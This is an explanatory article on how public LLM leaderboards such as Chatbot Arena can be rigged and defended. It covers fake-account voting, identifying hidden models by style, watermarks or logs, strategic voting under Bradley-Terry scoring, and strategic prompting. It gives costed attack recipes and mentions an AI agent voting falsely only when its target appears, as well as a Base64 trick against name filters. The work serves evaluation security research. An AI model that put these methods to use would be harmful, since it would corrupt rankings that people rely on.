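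Adding noise to the published scores also conflicts with openness. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since replaced, LMArena promised that from July 2025 it would publish all the votes behind the leaderboard so that anyone could reproduce it. With those votes, an attacker could calculate the true scores and ignore the false ones. Under its current policy, Arena promises to publish only a fraction of its data, which makes adding noise more practical but the ranking harder to audit.

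If each visitor saw different noise, an attacker with 450 accounts could average the scores shown to those accounts and remove most of the error. An AI agent may not even need the leaderboard. It can judge the two answers on their merits when the target is absent, voting much as an honest person would, and cast false votes only when the target appears. Noise in the published scores would not expose such an agent.

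### A million honest users

Even a test that works well produces many false alarms when most users are honest. A test set to a 1% false-positive rate will flag about 10,000 of every million honest accounts.

Suppose an attacker has added 450 accounts and the test catches 90% of them, or 405. The test also flags about 10,000 honest accounts, so fewer than 4% of the suspects belong to the attacker. A stricter threshold, which flags one honest account in ten thousand, would reduce the false alarms to 100. If the test then caught only half the attacker's accounts, 225 of the 325 suspects, or 69%, would belong to the attacker, but the other 225 false accounts would keep voting.

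An organiser can reasonably use such a list only in ways that suit the harm a mistake would do. Banning 10,000 honest people to stop 405 false accounts would be hard to defend, and accusing a company based on the list would be worse. Leaving suspicious votes out of the ranking does less harm, since it discards only about 1% of the honest votes. The organiser can also ask flagged users for a phone number or another CAPTCHA, so most people never see the extra check.

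Quietly discarding flagged votes still biases the ranking, because the false alarms aren't random. The test measures how far someone's choices differ from the average, so it is more likely to flag a specialist who notices errors that others miss, or a speaker of a language in which the usual favourites do badly. Removing their votes makes the ranking look more consistent and pushes it towards majority taste. An organiser could reduce this bias by comparing users with others who write similar prompts, though each group would then have fewer votes to establish what is normal.

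### What is known of real fraud

No organiser of a public AI arena appears to have named anyone for casting false votes. The published attacks on Chatbot Arena were simulated on recorded votes and did not affect the live ranking. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena's organisers said they knew of no attempt at adversarial voting, but they had not yet added some of the filters that might have revealed one.

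According to its changelogs, Arena strengthened a filter for repeated prompts in July 2025. The filter keeps only a limited number of votes on the most common prompts and discards about 10% of all votes. Another filter detects prompts that try to make a model reveal its name, which accounted for fewer than 4% of votes. Neither figure measures fraud, because many people type "hello" or ask a chatbot its name without wanting to influence a ranking.

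The filter added in September 2025 comes closer, since it removes the votes of users with statistically anomalous patterns. Arena said the filter was meant to remove arbitrary votes, which don't depend on the quality of the answers. Such votes could come from bored visitors clicking at random as well as from attackers. The announcement doesn't include the test, the threshold or the number of votes removed. In January 2026, Arena began applying its identity and data-quality filters more consistently and reported that rankings barely changed. This suggests that the affected votes had not strongly skewed the rankings in one direction, but it is little evidence about false votes that the filters missed both before and after the change.

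A small share of undetected votes could change the rankings. In simulations by Fleisig and colleagues, manipulating less than 2% of the votes moved many models up by two or three places. Arena could make its record of catching false votes easier to judge by regularly publishing how many votes each filter removes and which models those votes favoured. If the discarded votes repeatedly favoured one provider's models, outsiders would have a reason to investigate, although a rival could have cast them to make that provider look guilty.

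## Hiding which model is being judged

A voter usually needs to know which answer a model wrote to help it with false votes. Hiding the models' names until after the vote, known as blinding, therefore makes manipulation harder, as well as limiting the effect of brand loyalty.

Stopping a manipulator takes much more secrecy than preventing bias in honest voters. An honest voter just reads the two answers, so brand loyalty has little effect as long as the answers don't plainly reveal their source. A manipulator can use a program to identify the model behind each answer, and can repeat this over thousands of battles. Huang and colleagues call anonymity crucial for unbiased feedback, though they did not measure how much model names would sway honest voters.

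### Why models have recognisable habits

Each company chooses the example answers its language models learn from, so models develop different habits of wording, layout and content. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models and used 10,000 from each to train a program to recognise which model wrote an answer. On the remaining answers, the program was right 97.1% of the time, while guessing would be right 20% of the time. Words such as "certainly" and "overall" were typical of ChatGPT, and the phrase "according to the text" was typical of Claude. When the researchers removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words, accuracy was still 88.9%.

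To see where the habits come from, the researchers trained two different models on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A program's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They then trained two copies of one model, each on a different model's answers, and a program could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. The habits therefore come largely from the training examples, which helps explain why models from the same company are harder to distinguish.

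Huang and colleagues found that maths, coding, harmful requests and prompts in languages such as Chinese and Spanish revealed these habits most. A maths problem leaves a model many choices, such as the notation and the order of the steps, while "hello" leaves few. An attacker can try hundreds of prompts in advance and keep those on which the models differ most.

### How well a program can recognise a model

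The simplest way to identify a hidden model is to ask it. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, used questions such as "Who are you?" to trace 64 unreleased models on Chatbot Arena to ten providers, while another 14 remained unidentified. The replies usually give only the model's family, and Arena doesn't count battles with such replies. A manipulator therefore has to recognise the target model by its style.

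Huang and colleagues identified which model wrote an answer by counting how often each word appeared in it. For each prompt, they collected 50 answers from each of 22 models and trained a simple program to separate the target model's answers from the others. On the best prompts, the program was right more than 95% of the time for most models.

Fleisig and colleagues did not choose revealing prompts. They drew answers at random from Arena's published data and tried to identify ten models. Seven were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For these, the researchers calculated how probable each answer was according to each candidate model:

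score = (1 / T) × the sum of log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

Here T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer. A model usually gives its own answers a higher score than other models do. For all but one of the open-weight models, more than 80% of the answers that the researchers attributed to the model came from it, and the share for the remaining model was slightly lower. For many models, the first 30 tokens identified the source nearly as well as the whole answer did.

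The other three were closed GPT models, for which outsiders can't calculate these probabilities. The researchers instead asked each model the same question once and compared its answer, character by character, with the one they were trying to attribute. Only 40% to 50% of their attributions were correct, compared with 25% for guessing.

This lower figure is due more to a crude method than to closed models being harder to recognise. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) recognised the closed models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 in 91% to 100% of pairs. They trained a small model to imitate the target, blended the trained model with its original version to produce near-copies, and used these to teach a detector finer distinctions. The test covered only single English prompts, and one of the two answers always came from the target.

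Images are also easy to trace to the model that made them. In *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026) generated 30 pictures per prompt with each of 22 models, then matched an unknown picture to the model whose pictures it most resembled. This worked 91% of the time on prompts from a public image arena, and every time on 30 especially revealing prompts.

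| Experiment | Task | Guessing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, word counts | Say whether an answer is the target's, on a familiar English prompt | 50% | 92–96% |
| Cho and Kim, word counts | Pick the target's answer from two, on a new prompt | 50% | 71–89% |
| Cho and Kim, trained detector | Same | 50% | 91–100% |
| Min and colleagues, trained program | Name the model out of 25, on a new prompt | 4% | 79% |
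| Fleisig and colleagues, open-weight models | Attribute answers to the target | 25% | Over 80% |
| Fleisig and colleagues, GPT models | Same | 25% | 40–50% |
| Naseh and colleagues, images | Name the model out of 22 | 4.5% | 91% |

These results overstate what an attacker would achieve on Arena, because the target appeared far more often in the tests than it would there. In the 2024 simulation, it appeared in about one battle in 65, or one answer in 130. Suppose a program recognises 95% of the target's answers and wrongly flags 5% of all others. In 65 battles, it will usually flag the target's one answer, but also about six answers from other models. The simulated attacker cast 696 votes, roughly the number of battles that included the target, so few of those votes can have come from false alarms.

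Mistaken votes go to a scattering of other models, so they mostly waste effort, but they also make the account easier to catch because it looks more like a random voter. The attacker can demand stronger evidence before voting, but will then miss more of the target's answers. Naseh and colleagues measured this trade-off for an attacker who can generate images only with the target model. When the attacker limited false alarms to 1%, they recognised only 29% to 37% of the target's images.

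Hiding the models' identities in only some battles still helps somewhat. When Min and colleagues simulated an attacker who voted in every battle, the target model rose eight places if models were anonymous in a tenth of battles, and four to six places if they were anonymous in half.

### Why a provider has the best view

A provider's employees can identify its model on Arena by searching the company's logs for the answers they see. When several paragraphs match, the identification is almost always correct.

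Rewording the answers before voters see them wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the log also contains the prompts. If an employee types an unusual request into Arena and it reaches the company's servers a second later, the company's model is probably in the battle. The organiser could send the same request to models outside the battle as decoys, but it would have to pay for answers that nobody reads. It can run open-weight models on its own servers, so that the provider doesn't see the traffic.

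A provider can also watermark its model's text. In one common design, a secret key marks half the vocabulary as favoured before each word, and the model chooses from that half slightly more often than it otherwise would. Suppose 180 of the words in a 300-word answer, or 60%, are favoured. Ordinary text would average 150 and reach 180 by luck only about once in 3,000 answers. Readers wouldn't notice the difference, but anyone with the key could count the favoured words. The provider could also train its model to respond oddly to secret prompts, though a rule against reusing prompts would make this less useful.

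Huang and colleagues argued that logs, watermarks and secret prompts would help a provider recognise its own model's answers, but did not test them. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested a simpler method that relies on a provider's access to its model's word probabilities. Using three open-weight models, they checked how often an answer used words to which the target model had given a high probability. They recognised 91% to 100% of the target's answers but also wrongly flagged 10% to 13% of the others. Because of these false alarms, a log would be far more useful on Arena than this method.

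### What the defences cost

Discarding battles in which a model names itself does little harm to the ranking, since few people need a chatbot's name for their work. However, an attacker can ask for the name in Base64, a code that turns text into letters and digits, and a filter that searches for names in plain text may miss it. The filter also doesn't stop an attacker from recognizing a model by its style.

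The estimate that requiring new prompts raises the cost of an attack to $99,450 assumes that the attacker needs a new recognition program for each new prompt. Min and colleagues trained programs on 4,000 prompts, and these programs also worked on new prompts. On answers from the real Chatbot Arena, they identified the right model for 161 of 180 answers to new prompts.

Training one such program took 100,000 answers, 4,000 from each of 25 models. These would cost $256 at the highest price used in the earlier example. With $450 for accounts, the attack would cost about $700 plus a few hours of computing. The program would be less accurate than one built for a single prompt, so the attacker might need more interactions, but the rule would now add far less than $99,000 to the cost.

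New prompts are a greater obstacle to attackers in image arenas. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) concludes that changing the prompts gives limited protection, because the models remain distinguishable on prompts the attacker has never seen. But its method needs new reference images for each prompt. Five images per model cost about $5.40 per prompt and give roughly 85% accuracy, so covering 45,000 new prompts would cost about $243,000.

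A strict rule against repeated prompts would also make the ranking less realistic, since honest users often ask the same questions. According to Zhao and colleagues, in 2024 Chatbot Arena removed duplicates only among the most frequent 0.1% of prompts.

The organiser could also try to make the answers look alike. When Sun and colleagues told four open-weight models to write a single paragraph of at most 100 words, accuracy at identifying which model wrote an answer fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%. Telling the models not to use lists, bold type or other formatting reduced it to 91.4%.

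Another option is to have a second model rewrite every answer. *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025) gives instructions for doing this while preserving the meaning, length and tone. But paraphrasing may hide little, since Sun and colleagues trained a program that still named the source 91.4% of the time after another model paraphrased the five chat models' answers. Summaries reduced this to 58.1%, but voters would then be judging summaries instead of the original answers. Rewriting may also remove wording that voters care about, for example in a letter of condolence.

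Disguising images involves the same trade-off. Naseh and colleagues altered pictures slightly to confuse recognition programs. The mildest changes lowered the programs' accuracy from 90% to 75%, and the strongest lowered it to 46% but were more visible. Arena's corrections for length and formatting don't help hide a model's identity, because they adjust the scores after people have voted on the original answers.

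Fleisig and colleagues recommend preventing users from viewing many battles without voting. This targets an attacker who skips 64 battles and votes only in the sixty-fifth. But honest visitors often don't vote either. Arena's reported totals work out to about one vote for every 8.5 conversations, although some of those conversations may not have been battles.

A strict limit on skipping would encourage people to click on anything just to continue. Zhao and colleagues found that randomizing 10% of votes moved two of the three models they examined by five places. An attacker could also stay within the limit by voting for the higher-ranked model whenever the target is absent. Frequent skipping is therefore a better reason to check an account than to block it.

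### Manipulation that needs no identification

Even perfect blinding would stop only people who need to know which model wrote an answer. It would not prevent the two other attacks that Fleisig and colleagues tested: choosing prompts that suit a model (strategic prompting) and entering additional models to change another model's rank (strategic nomination).

Hiding which model is being judged also doesn't stop a provider from training its model to write in a style that voters like, or from testing several unreleased versions and publishing only the one that scores best. These methods can work even if every voter is honest and doesn't know which model is which.

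## How far votes can move a ranking

An attacker who can recognise a model still has to cast enough votes to move it, and the number needed varies widely. In one simulation based on real Chatbot Arena votes, moving a model up one place took 126 false votes near the bottom of the ranking and 903 near the top. Attackers can also move their favoured model by voting in battles where it doesn't appear, because the Bradley-Terry model fits all the scores together.

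### How a vote between B and C moves A

Suppose an arena has three models, and each pair has met 100 times.

| Battle | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | 50 wins each |
| A against C | A won 60, C won 40 |
| B against C | B won 61, C won 39 |

The Bradley-Terry fit puts B about 2.4 points ahead of A, because B did slightly better against C than A did. If someone then casts two false votes for C over B, B has won 61 of 102 battles against C, or 59.8%, just below A's 60%. The new fit puts A ahead by about half a point, although A took part in neither of the new battles.

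A vote moves the scores more when it contradicts what the model predicted:

change in the gap ≈ (outcome − predicted probability) × sensitivity

Here the outcome is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the sensitivity shrinks as more battles connect the models. Before the false votes, the fit gave B about a 61% chance of beating C, so a vote for C was unexpected, and the first one closed the gap between A and B by 1.4 points. A vote for A over C would have closed it by only 0.9 points, since A usually wins that battle. A's supporters can gain more by falsely voting for C over B than by voting for A against a weak opponent. The most useful vote is for A over B, which would have tied A and B exactly.

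### The Borda count and strategic voting

Elections have long had this weakness. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry fit puts the alternatives in the same order as a Borda count. In a Borda count, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked below it. With pairwise votes, the equivalent score is a model's average chance of being preferred to another model.

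The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores predict exactly as many wins for each competitor as it actually had, so if all pairs have met equally often, the competitor with more wins has the higher score. In the example, B started ahead because it had won 111 of its 200 battles and A had won 110.

The theorem assumes that votes are unlimited and that each pair is equally likely to be drawn. Arena's weights correct for unequal draws, so its ranking should behave approximately like a Borda count. The theorem does not assume that voters agree with one another or that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

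A Borda count encourages strategic voting, which is voting to help a favourite instead of reporting a true preference. In an election with five voters, three rank the candidates B, A, C, and two rank them A, B, C. First place earns two points and second place earns one, so B wins with eight points to A's seven. If A's two supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B drops to six points and A wins, although three of the five voters prefer B. In an arena, A's supporters can do the same by voting for C in battles between B and C.

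Fleisig and colleagues cite research by the political scientist Benjamin Reilly that documents effective strategic voting in Kiribati, a Pacific island nation that uses a Borda count in some elections.

A different aggregation rule could make strategic voting harder, but none can rule it out. Gibbard proved in 1973 that any voting rule that doesn't involve chance and has three or more possible outcomes either lets one voter dictate the result or sometimes rewards a strategic vote.

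### What simulated attackers achieved

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes a 2024 simulation based on about 1.7 million recorded votes. The simulated attacker voted only when the target model seemed to appear. The number of votes needed to change the target's rank depended heavily on its starting rank.

| Starting place | Votes already counted | Place reached | False votes needed |
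|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 77,509 | 2nd | 903 |
| 5th | 47,703 | 4th | 322 |
| 5th | 47,703 | 1st | 3,127 |
| 129th | 2,443 | 128th | 126 |
| 129th | 2,443 | 125th | 381 |

Moving low-ranked models took about 30% as many false votes as moving high-ranked ones, mainly because they had fewer real votes. The same pattern appeared among the leaders. Pushing the third-placed model down one place took 3,125 votes, but pushing down the fourth, which had a quarter as many real votes, took 163. The number of real votes doesn't explain the whole contrast, because the gaps between models also differed.

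Min and colleagues, in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tested how much an attacker gains by voting in every battle instead of voting only for the target model when it appears. They used about 1.7 million votes on 129 models. An attacker voting in every battle chose the vote that would most improve the target's score relative to the model one place above it. With 20,000 new battles and all the models' names known, voting only for the target raised it by about four places on average, and voting in every battle raised it by about ten.

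Voting in every battle had the greatest advantage over selective voting when the target model rarely appeared. If the organiser never drew the target, the selective attacker gained nothing, while the attacker who voted in every battle still moved it up five places. Hiding a model from suspicious accounts would therefore not fully protect its rank. Even 100,000 honest votes cast at the same time reduced the gain from voting in every battle by no more than about one place.

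Min and colleagues also ran a smaller test, with 25 models and about 23,000 votes on English prompts, in which the attacker had to use a trained program to identify the models. Voting in every battle raised four target models by about five places on average, compared with about two for selective voting with perfect identification. On a leaderboard that corrected for answer length, the attack's average gain was about four places.

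Fleisig and colleagues tried similar attacks on a public Arena dataset of just over 100,000 votes and 55 models. They added up to 10,000 strategic votes, or about 10%, in battles between random pairs. For each battle, they calculated which winner would help the target model more. The largest gain was 20 places, and 23 models rose by more than ten. Eight models could reach the top five.

They also tested a rule that needs no calculation: vote for the target if it appears, and otherwise vote for the worse answer. This raised models by up to 15 places and brought 15 of them into the top five, more than the method that needs calculation did. Voting for worse answers lowers the strong models above the target. It also raises the weak ones below it, but they usually have further to climb before they overtake it. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes with either method.

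An attacker who follows this rule has to recognise only one model, but votes very differently from an honest voter. In battles where 80% of people prefer the stronger model, the likelihood test described earlier would flag such an account after three votes. The attacker could mix in honest votes, but would need more votes in total to reach the same rank.

### Rankings that depend on a handful of votes

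In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes they would have to remove from a dataset to change its top-ranked model, without assuming an attacker. Checking every possible set of votes is impractical, since a dataset of 57,477 votes contains about 1.65 billion pairs alone. They instead estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the scores to confirm the change.

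Removing two votes from a Chatbot Arena dataset of that size changed which model ranked first. In those votes, the second-placed model, a version of GPT-4, had unexpectedly lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those two votes, it overtook the leader, another version of GPT-4. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

Removing votes at random had far less effect. When the researchers removed a random 1% of the votes, about 575, the leader kept its place in 77 of 100 trials. In every other dataset they tested, the leader kept its place in every trial. The two votes mattered because of which votes they were, and an attacker can likewise choose votes for their effect on the ranking.

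Attackers usually can't delete other people's votes, so the effect of adding or changing votes matters more for manipulation. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) compared deleting, adding and changing votes in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*. They searched for the fewest votes that would change the leader, up to 5% of each dataset.

| Dataset | Votes | Removed (Huang, Shen and colleagues) | Removed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Reversed | Added |
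|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Vision Arena | About 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 | None found |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 | None found |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 | None found |

Reversing a vote is the most efficient change because it takes a win from one model and gives it to another. It has the same effect as a voter lying in a battle they would otherwise have judged honestly. The counts are upper limits on the number of votes needed, since both methods rely on estimates of influence and can miss a smaller set. The two results for WebDev Arena, 18 and 179, show how far off a search can be. A search can also miss every such set, so "none found" doesn't mean none exists.

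Adding nine votes changed the leader on Chatbot Arena, even when every added vote had to agree with the existing ranking. A model's score rises slightly when it beats an opponent it was expected to beat, so someone who chooses the pairings can raise the score without any false votes. This method is open to Arena's organiser but not to its voters, who can't choose the pairings.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also used their influence estimates to plan more efficient attacks. They needed about 74 votes on average to move a model into or out of a chosen group at the top, compared with 92 for Min and colleagues' method.

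MT-Bench's ranking was much harder to change than those of the public arenas. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest this may be because it has 80 carefully designed questions and used expert judges. But it also ranked only six models, with an average of 224 votes per pair, while the Chatbot Arena dataset had 64 models and about 29 votes per pair. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of better judges from that of more votes per pair. Rankings based on sports results, which involve no opinion, can be just as fragile. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top-ranked NBA team.

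### Careless voters

Some people vote without reading the answers. Zhao and colleagues simulated this by randomising 10% of the votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset. Two models moved five places, one rising from 39th to 34th and the other falling from 36th to 41st. When the same share of votes instead favoured the model that had fallen, it rose to 29th.

The Borda equivalence suggests that careless votes are less of a threat than these results imply. If 10% of all votes are random, a model that used to win a fraction *w* of its battles will on average win 0.9*w* + 0.05. This pulls every model towards 50% but leaves the order unchanged. The changes in rank that Zhao and colleagues found therefore probably came from chance, which matters more when models have few votes. Between them, the three models they tested appeared in fewer than 10% of the battles. In a large arena, random votes should mostly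 shrink the gaps between models, which makes the ranking easier for someone else to manipulate.

Careless votes do more damage if they share a pattern, such as a habit of choosing longer answers. Careless votes are also hard to find. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions, with clear instructions and unlimited time. The students' agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If careful judges disagree this much, an organiser can't identify a careless voter by checking whether their individual votes differ from other people's. The organiser could instead compare each person's overall ranking of the models, but few visitors cast enough votes for that. Nobody has a good estimate of how many votes on public arenas are careless.

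### What determines leverage

Strategic voting moves a model most easily when many rivals score just above it, because a small rise in score then overtakes many of them at once. Of the traits Fleisig and colleagues examined, the number of models up to 50 points above a model best predicted how easily strategic voting could move it.

The number of votes a model already has also matters. The table below shows how many extra wins it needs, assuming it faces equally strong opponents whose scores stay fixed.

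| Votes already counted for the model | 95% confidence interval | Extra wins to gain five points | Extra wins to move beyond the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±22 points | 15 | 66 |
| 10,000 | ±7 points | 146 | 200 |
| 100,000 | ±2 points | 1,460 | 620 |

Models on Arena's Text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 averaged about 43,000 votes each. A model with that many votes would need about 630 extra wins to gain five points, enough to climb from tenth place to sixth. A model that had just reached Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes would need about 15 extra wins to gain the same five points.

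A single vote can also have a large effect when few battles connect one group of models to another. Suppose two groups have met in only 20 battles and won ten each. One more vote between them raises every model in the winning group by about 17 points relative to every model in the other, no matter how many votes have been cast within each group. This could happen when an organiser adds several new models and mostly compares them with one another. Removing a well-connected model can also disturb a ranking. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena dataset, 28 others changed places, one of them by ten.

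The number of votes needed to move a ranking grows roughly in proportion to the size of the arena. Fleisig and colleagues repeated their attacks on datasets between a quarter and twice the size of the original, manipulating about 10% of the votes each time, and the largest gains in rank stayed about the same. If gaining two or three places takes 2% of the votes, an attacker would need about 2,000 votes in the original dataset and 185,000 on Arena's Text leaderboard.

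This estimate becomes less certain as the arena gets larger. The researchers built larger datasets by drawing repeatedly from the original votes, so the models and the gaps between them hardly changed. A real arena also gains new models as it grows. These start with few votes and can narrow the gaps between scores, so an attacker may be able to move a new model on a huge leaderboard almost as easily as on a small one. Leaderboards for particular tasks are even easier to manipulate. Fleisig and colleagues noted that Arena's code and search rankings had about as many votes as their own dataset.

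### Which remedies help

Confidence intervals account for chance, but they give little protection against deliberate votes. The number of extra wins needed to move a model beyond its interval grows only with the square root of its vote total. A model with 1,000 votes needs extra wins equal to nearly 7% of that total, while a model with 100,000 votes needs about 0.6%. As votes accumulate, the intervals narrow and the ranking looks more certain, but an attacker needs a smaller share of the votes to produce a change that looks statistically significant.

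Tied ranks can offer more protection. Under a rule that Chatbot Arena has used, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so models with overlapping intervals can tie. Huang, Shen and colleagues found that changing which models were in first place on Chatbot Arena required removing 29 votes under this rule, compared with two without it. In Search Arena, the rule instead lowered the number from 61 to 25, because a single model joining the tie counted as a change.

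Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked of two neighbouring models had to overtake the other by more than the width of their intervals. This took 13 times as many changed votes on average, but only 12 reversed votes out of 57,477 for the models in 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena. Tied ranks also help only people who use them, and a headline or a bet may depend on the raw rank alone.

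An organiser can collect votes more efficiently through active sampling, which means choosing the pairs of models whose results would be most informative. In tests by Oyarhoseini and colleagues, 12 votes on pairs chosen this way narrowed a model's confidence interval by 0.2% to 0.7%, while 12 votes on random pairs barely changed it. In most datasets, their method also did slightly better than the kind of active sampling Chatbot Arena had used. But active sampling doesn't stop an attacker, who receives the same informative battles as everyone else.

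Manipulation can be easier if the arena favours new models when choosing which ones to pair. On 13 October 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a program to send 100 prompts to the live Chatbot Arena, voting only for ties to avoid distorting the results. Two models that were publicly released two days later each wrote 10% of the answers. With two answers per battle, each model appeared in about one battle in five. At that rate, the 696 votes in the earlier cost example would take about 3,500 interactions instead of 45,000. An organiser can limit this by spreading a new model's battles over a longer period, but ranking the model then takes longer.

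Robust estimation would give unusual votes less weight when fitting the ratings. Oyarhoseini and colleagues list it as future work, but Min and colleagues tested a crude version that discards votes for a model with less than a 30% chance of winning. The attacker who voted in every battle still gained six or seven places, down from nine or ten under a much looser filter. The filter also discards honest votes for unexpected winners, such as a specialised model that does well on a few difficult tasks. It never applies to models less than about 147 points apart, so it would not discard any votes between the top 15 models on Arena's November list.

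Judging an account's votes together may work better than judging them one at a time. Fleisig and colleagues suggest checking whether an account's votes consistently improve one model's rank, including votes in battles without that model. An honest person's votes should help a given model in some battles and hurt it in others. An attacker can weaken this test, like other tests of voting behaviour, by spreading votes over many accounts.

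An organiser could also measure how fragile a ranking is before publishing it. The search that Huang, Shen and colleagues designed took less than three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes. If a new leader's place depended on a handful of votes, the organiser could inspect those votes, collect more battles between the leading models, or delay the update. It could also publish how many votes would overturn each place, but not which ones, since a list of the most influential votes would show an attacker what to imitate.

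## Who chooses the questions

People can also shift a ranking by changing the mix of prompts, even if they vote honestly. An Arena score is an average over prompts, so the more often visitors send one kind of prompt, the more it counts.

Suppose a model wins 65% of its battles in one language and 45% in all others. Its overall win rate is

win rate = s × 65% + (1 − s) × 45%

where s is the language's share of battles. When s is 2%, the win rate is 45.4%. If the model's supporters send enough prompts in that language to raise s to 20%, the win rate climbs to 49%, which adds about 25 points to the model's score. The model is no better than before, and every voter has honestly picked the answer they preferred.

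Changing an established model's rank this way takes many prompts. Raising a language from 2% to 20% of votes requires extra votes equal to 22.5% of all existing ones, or about 2.1 million on Arena's Text leaderboard of November 2026. A new model's rank is much easier to change, because only battles since its launch count towards its win rate. If it appears in one battle in five, as Zhao and colleagues observed for two new models in 2024, it gets its first 1,000 votes by the time visitors have cast 5,000 in total. To raise the language's share of those 5,000 to 20%, the model's supporters would need to cast about 920 of them. At one minute per vote and $15 an hour, this would cost about $230. The gain fades as ordinary votes accumulate, but it is largest around the launch, when a high rank attracts the most publicity.

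### Adding prompts that suit a model

Fleisig and colleagues call this strategic prompting and tested it on their public Arena dataset. For each model, they found the language in which it ranked highest and added up to 10,000 battles in that language, copied at random from the dataset. Models rose by up to 15 places. Reka Core went from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. Adding as few as 500 prompts changed some models' ranks.

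Sorting prompts in any other way would also work. When the researchers sorted them by whether they involved complexity, creativity, domain knowledge or maths, models rose by up to 14 places. A surge of creative requests is also harder for an organiser to spot than a surge of prompts in Croatian.

The language results probably overstate what new prompts would achieve. The researchers accepted any language with at least 20 battles. Twenty battles contain 40 answers, fewer than one for each of the 55 models, so a model could top the ranking in such a language by winning once or twice. Adding 10,000 copies would repeat each result about 500 times, including the lucky ones. In a real campaign, new prompts would produce new results, and some of the model's apparent advantage would disappear. In the researchers' regression, models whose best language had few battles tended to gain more, which is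 consistent with this. Sorting by type probably produces larger groups than the rarest languages, so the 14-place gain may be a better guide.

Strategic prompting works without identifying any model. If Reka Core is unusually good at Hungarian, someone who writes in Hungarian and always picks the better answer will vote for it more often than other people do, without knowing when it is present. Tests for unusual voting patterns don't help much, because this person's votes look like those of any other Hungarian speaker.

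The campaign also doesn't break any voting rules, since its votes are honest and Arena lets visitors submit as many prompts as they like. A Hungarian newspaper could have the same effect on the ranking by recommending the site to its readers. The campaign and the recommendation differ only in intent, which the organiser can't see in the data.

The skew can remain after the campaign ends. Fleisig and colleagues point out that if an organiser later builds a fixed test from an arena's prompts, that test will favour the same model and others like it.

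### What people ask on Arena

Arena's mix of prompts is unusual even without a campaign. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes from April to July 2025. About 30% of the prompts were about programming and software development. More than 1,000 were just greetings, yet voters picked a winner in 79% of those battles. Another 205 asked how many r's there are in "strawberry". According to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), the four most common prompt languages in the same data were English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. Polish was more common than Spanish or Hindi, which have many times more speakers.

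These proportions matter because different topics produce different rankings. Jung and colleagues compared each topic's ranking with the overall one using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.93 for questions about servers and storage but 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. If more visitors had asked about data processing, Claude models would have ranked higher overall.

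Rankings also differ by language. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) ranked models separately for each language family and found that the overall top five moved by 5 to 14 places on average. Grok-4 fell to 52nd, last place, for Afro-Asiatic languages. Some of these differences may be due to thin data. In Italian creative writing, for example, the researchers describe a Bradley-Terry fit that ranked four models even though they had been compared only as two separate pairs.

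### Repeated prompts and a game-theoretic remedy

A skewed set of prompts can also influence which models companies build. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated developers who released one model after another, each chosen to get the highest Elo rating on a fixed set of prompts. The models improved mainly in the skill that the prompts tested most. The skew grew when the simulation added prompts chosen for how well they separated the models.

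Their remedy treats evaluation as a game with three players. The first chooses a prompt and is rewarded when the prompt separates two models. The second, the king, chooses a model and is rewarded when its answer wins. The third, the rebel, chooses a challenger and is penalised for picking the same model as the king. A program searches for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. It then rates each model by how well the king would do by choosing it while the other two players keep their equilibrium strategies.

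If nine of ten prompts are copies of one another, a plain average gives them 90% of the weight. Liu and colleagues' method treats the copies as a single prompt because they have identical effects.

They tested it on 500 prompts and 17 models, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro also ranked first, so they added copies of prompts on which it did badly. With 250 copies, it dropped well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500 copies. The test shows how differently the two methods respond to repetition, but it is weak evidence of which model was best, because an AI judge may favour its own answers.

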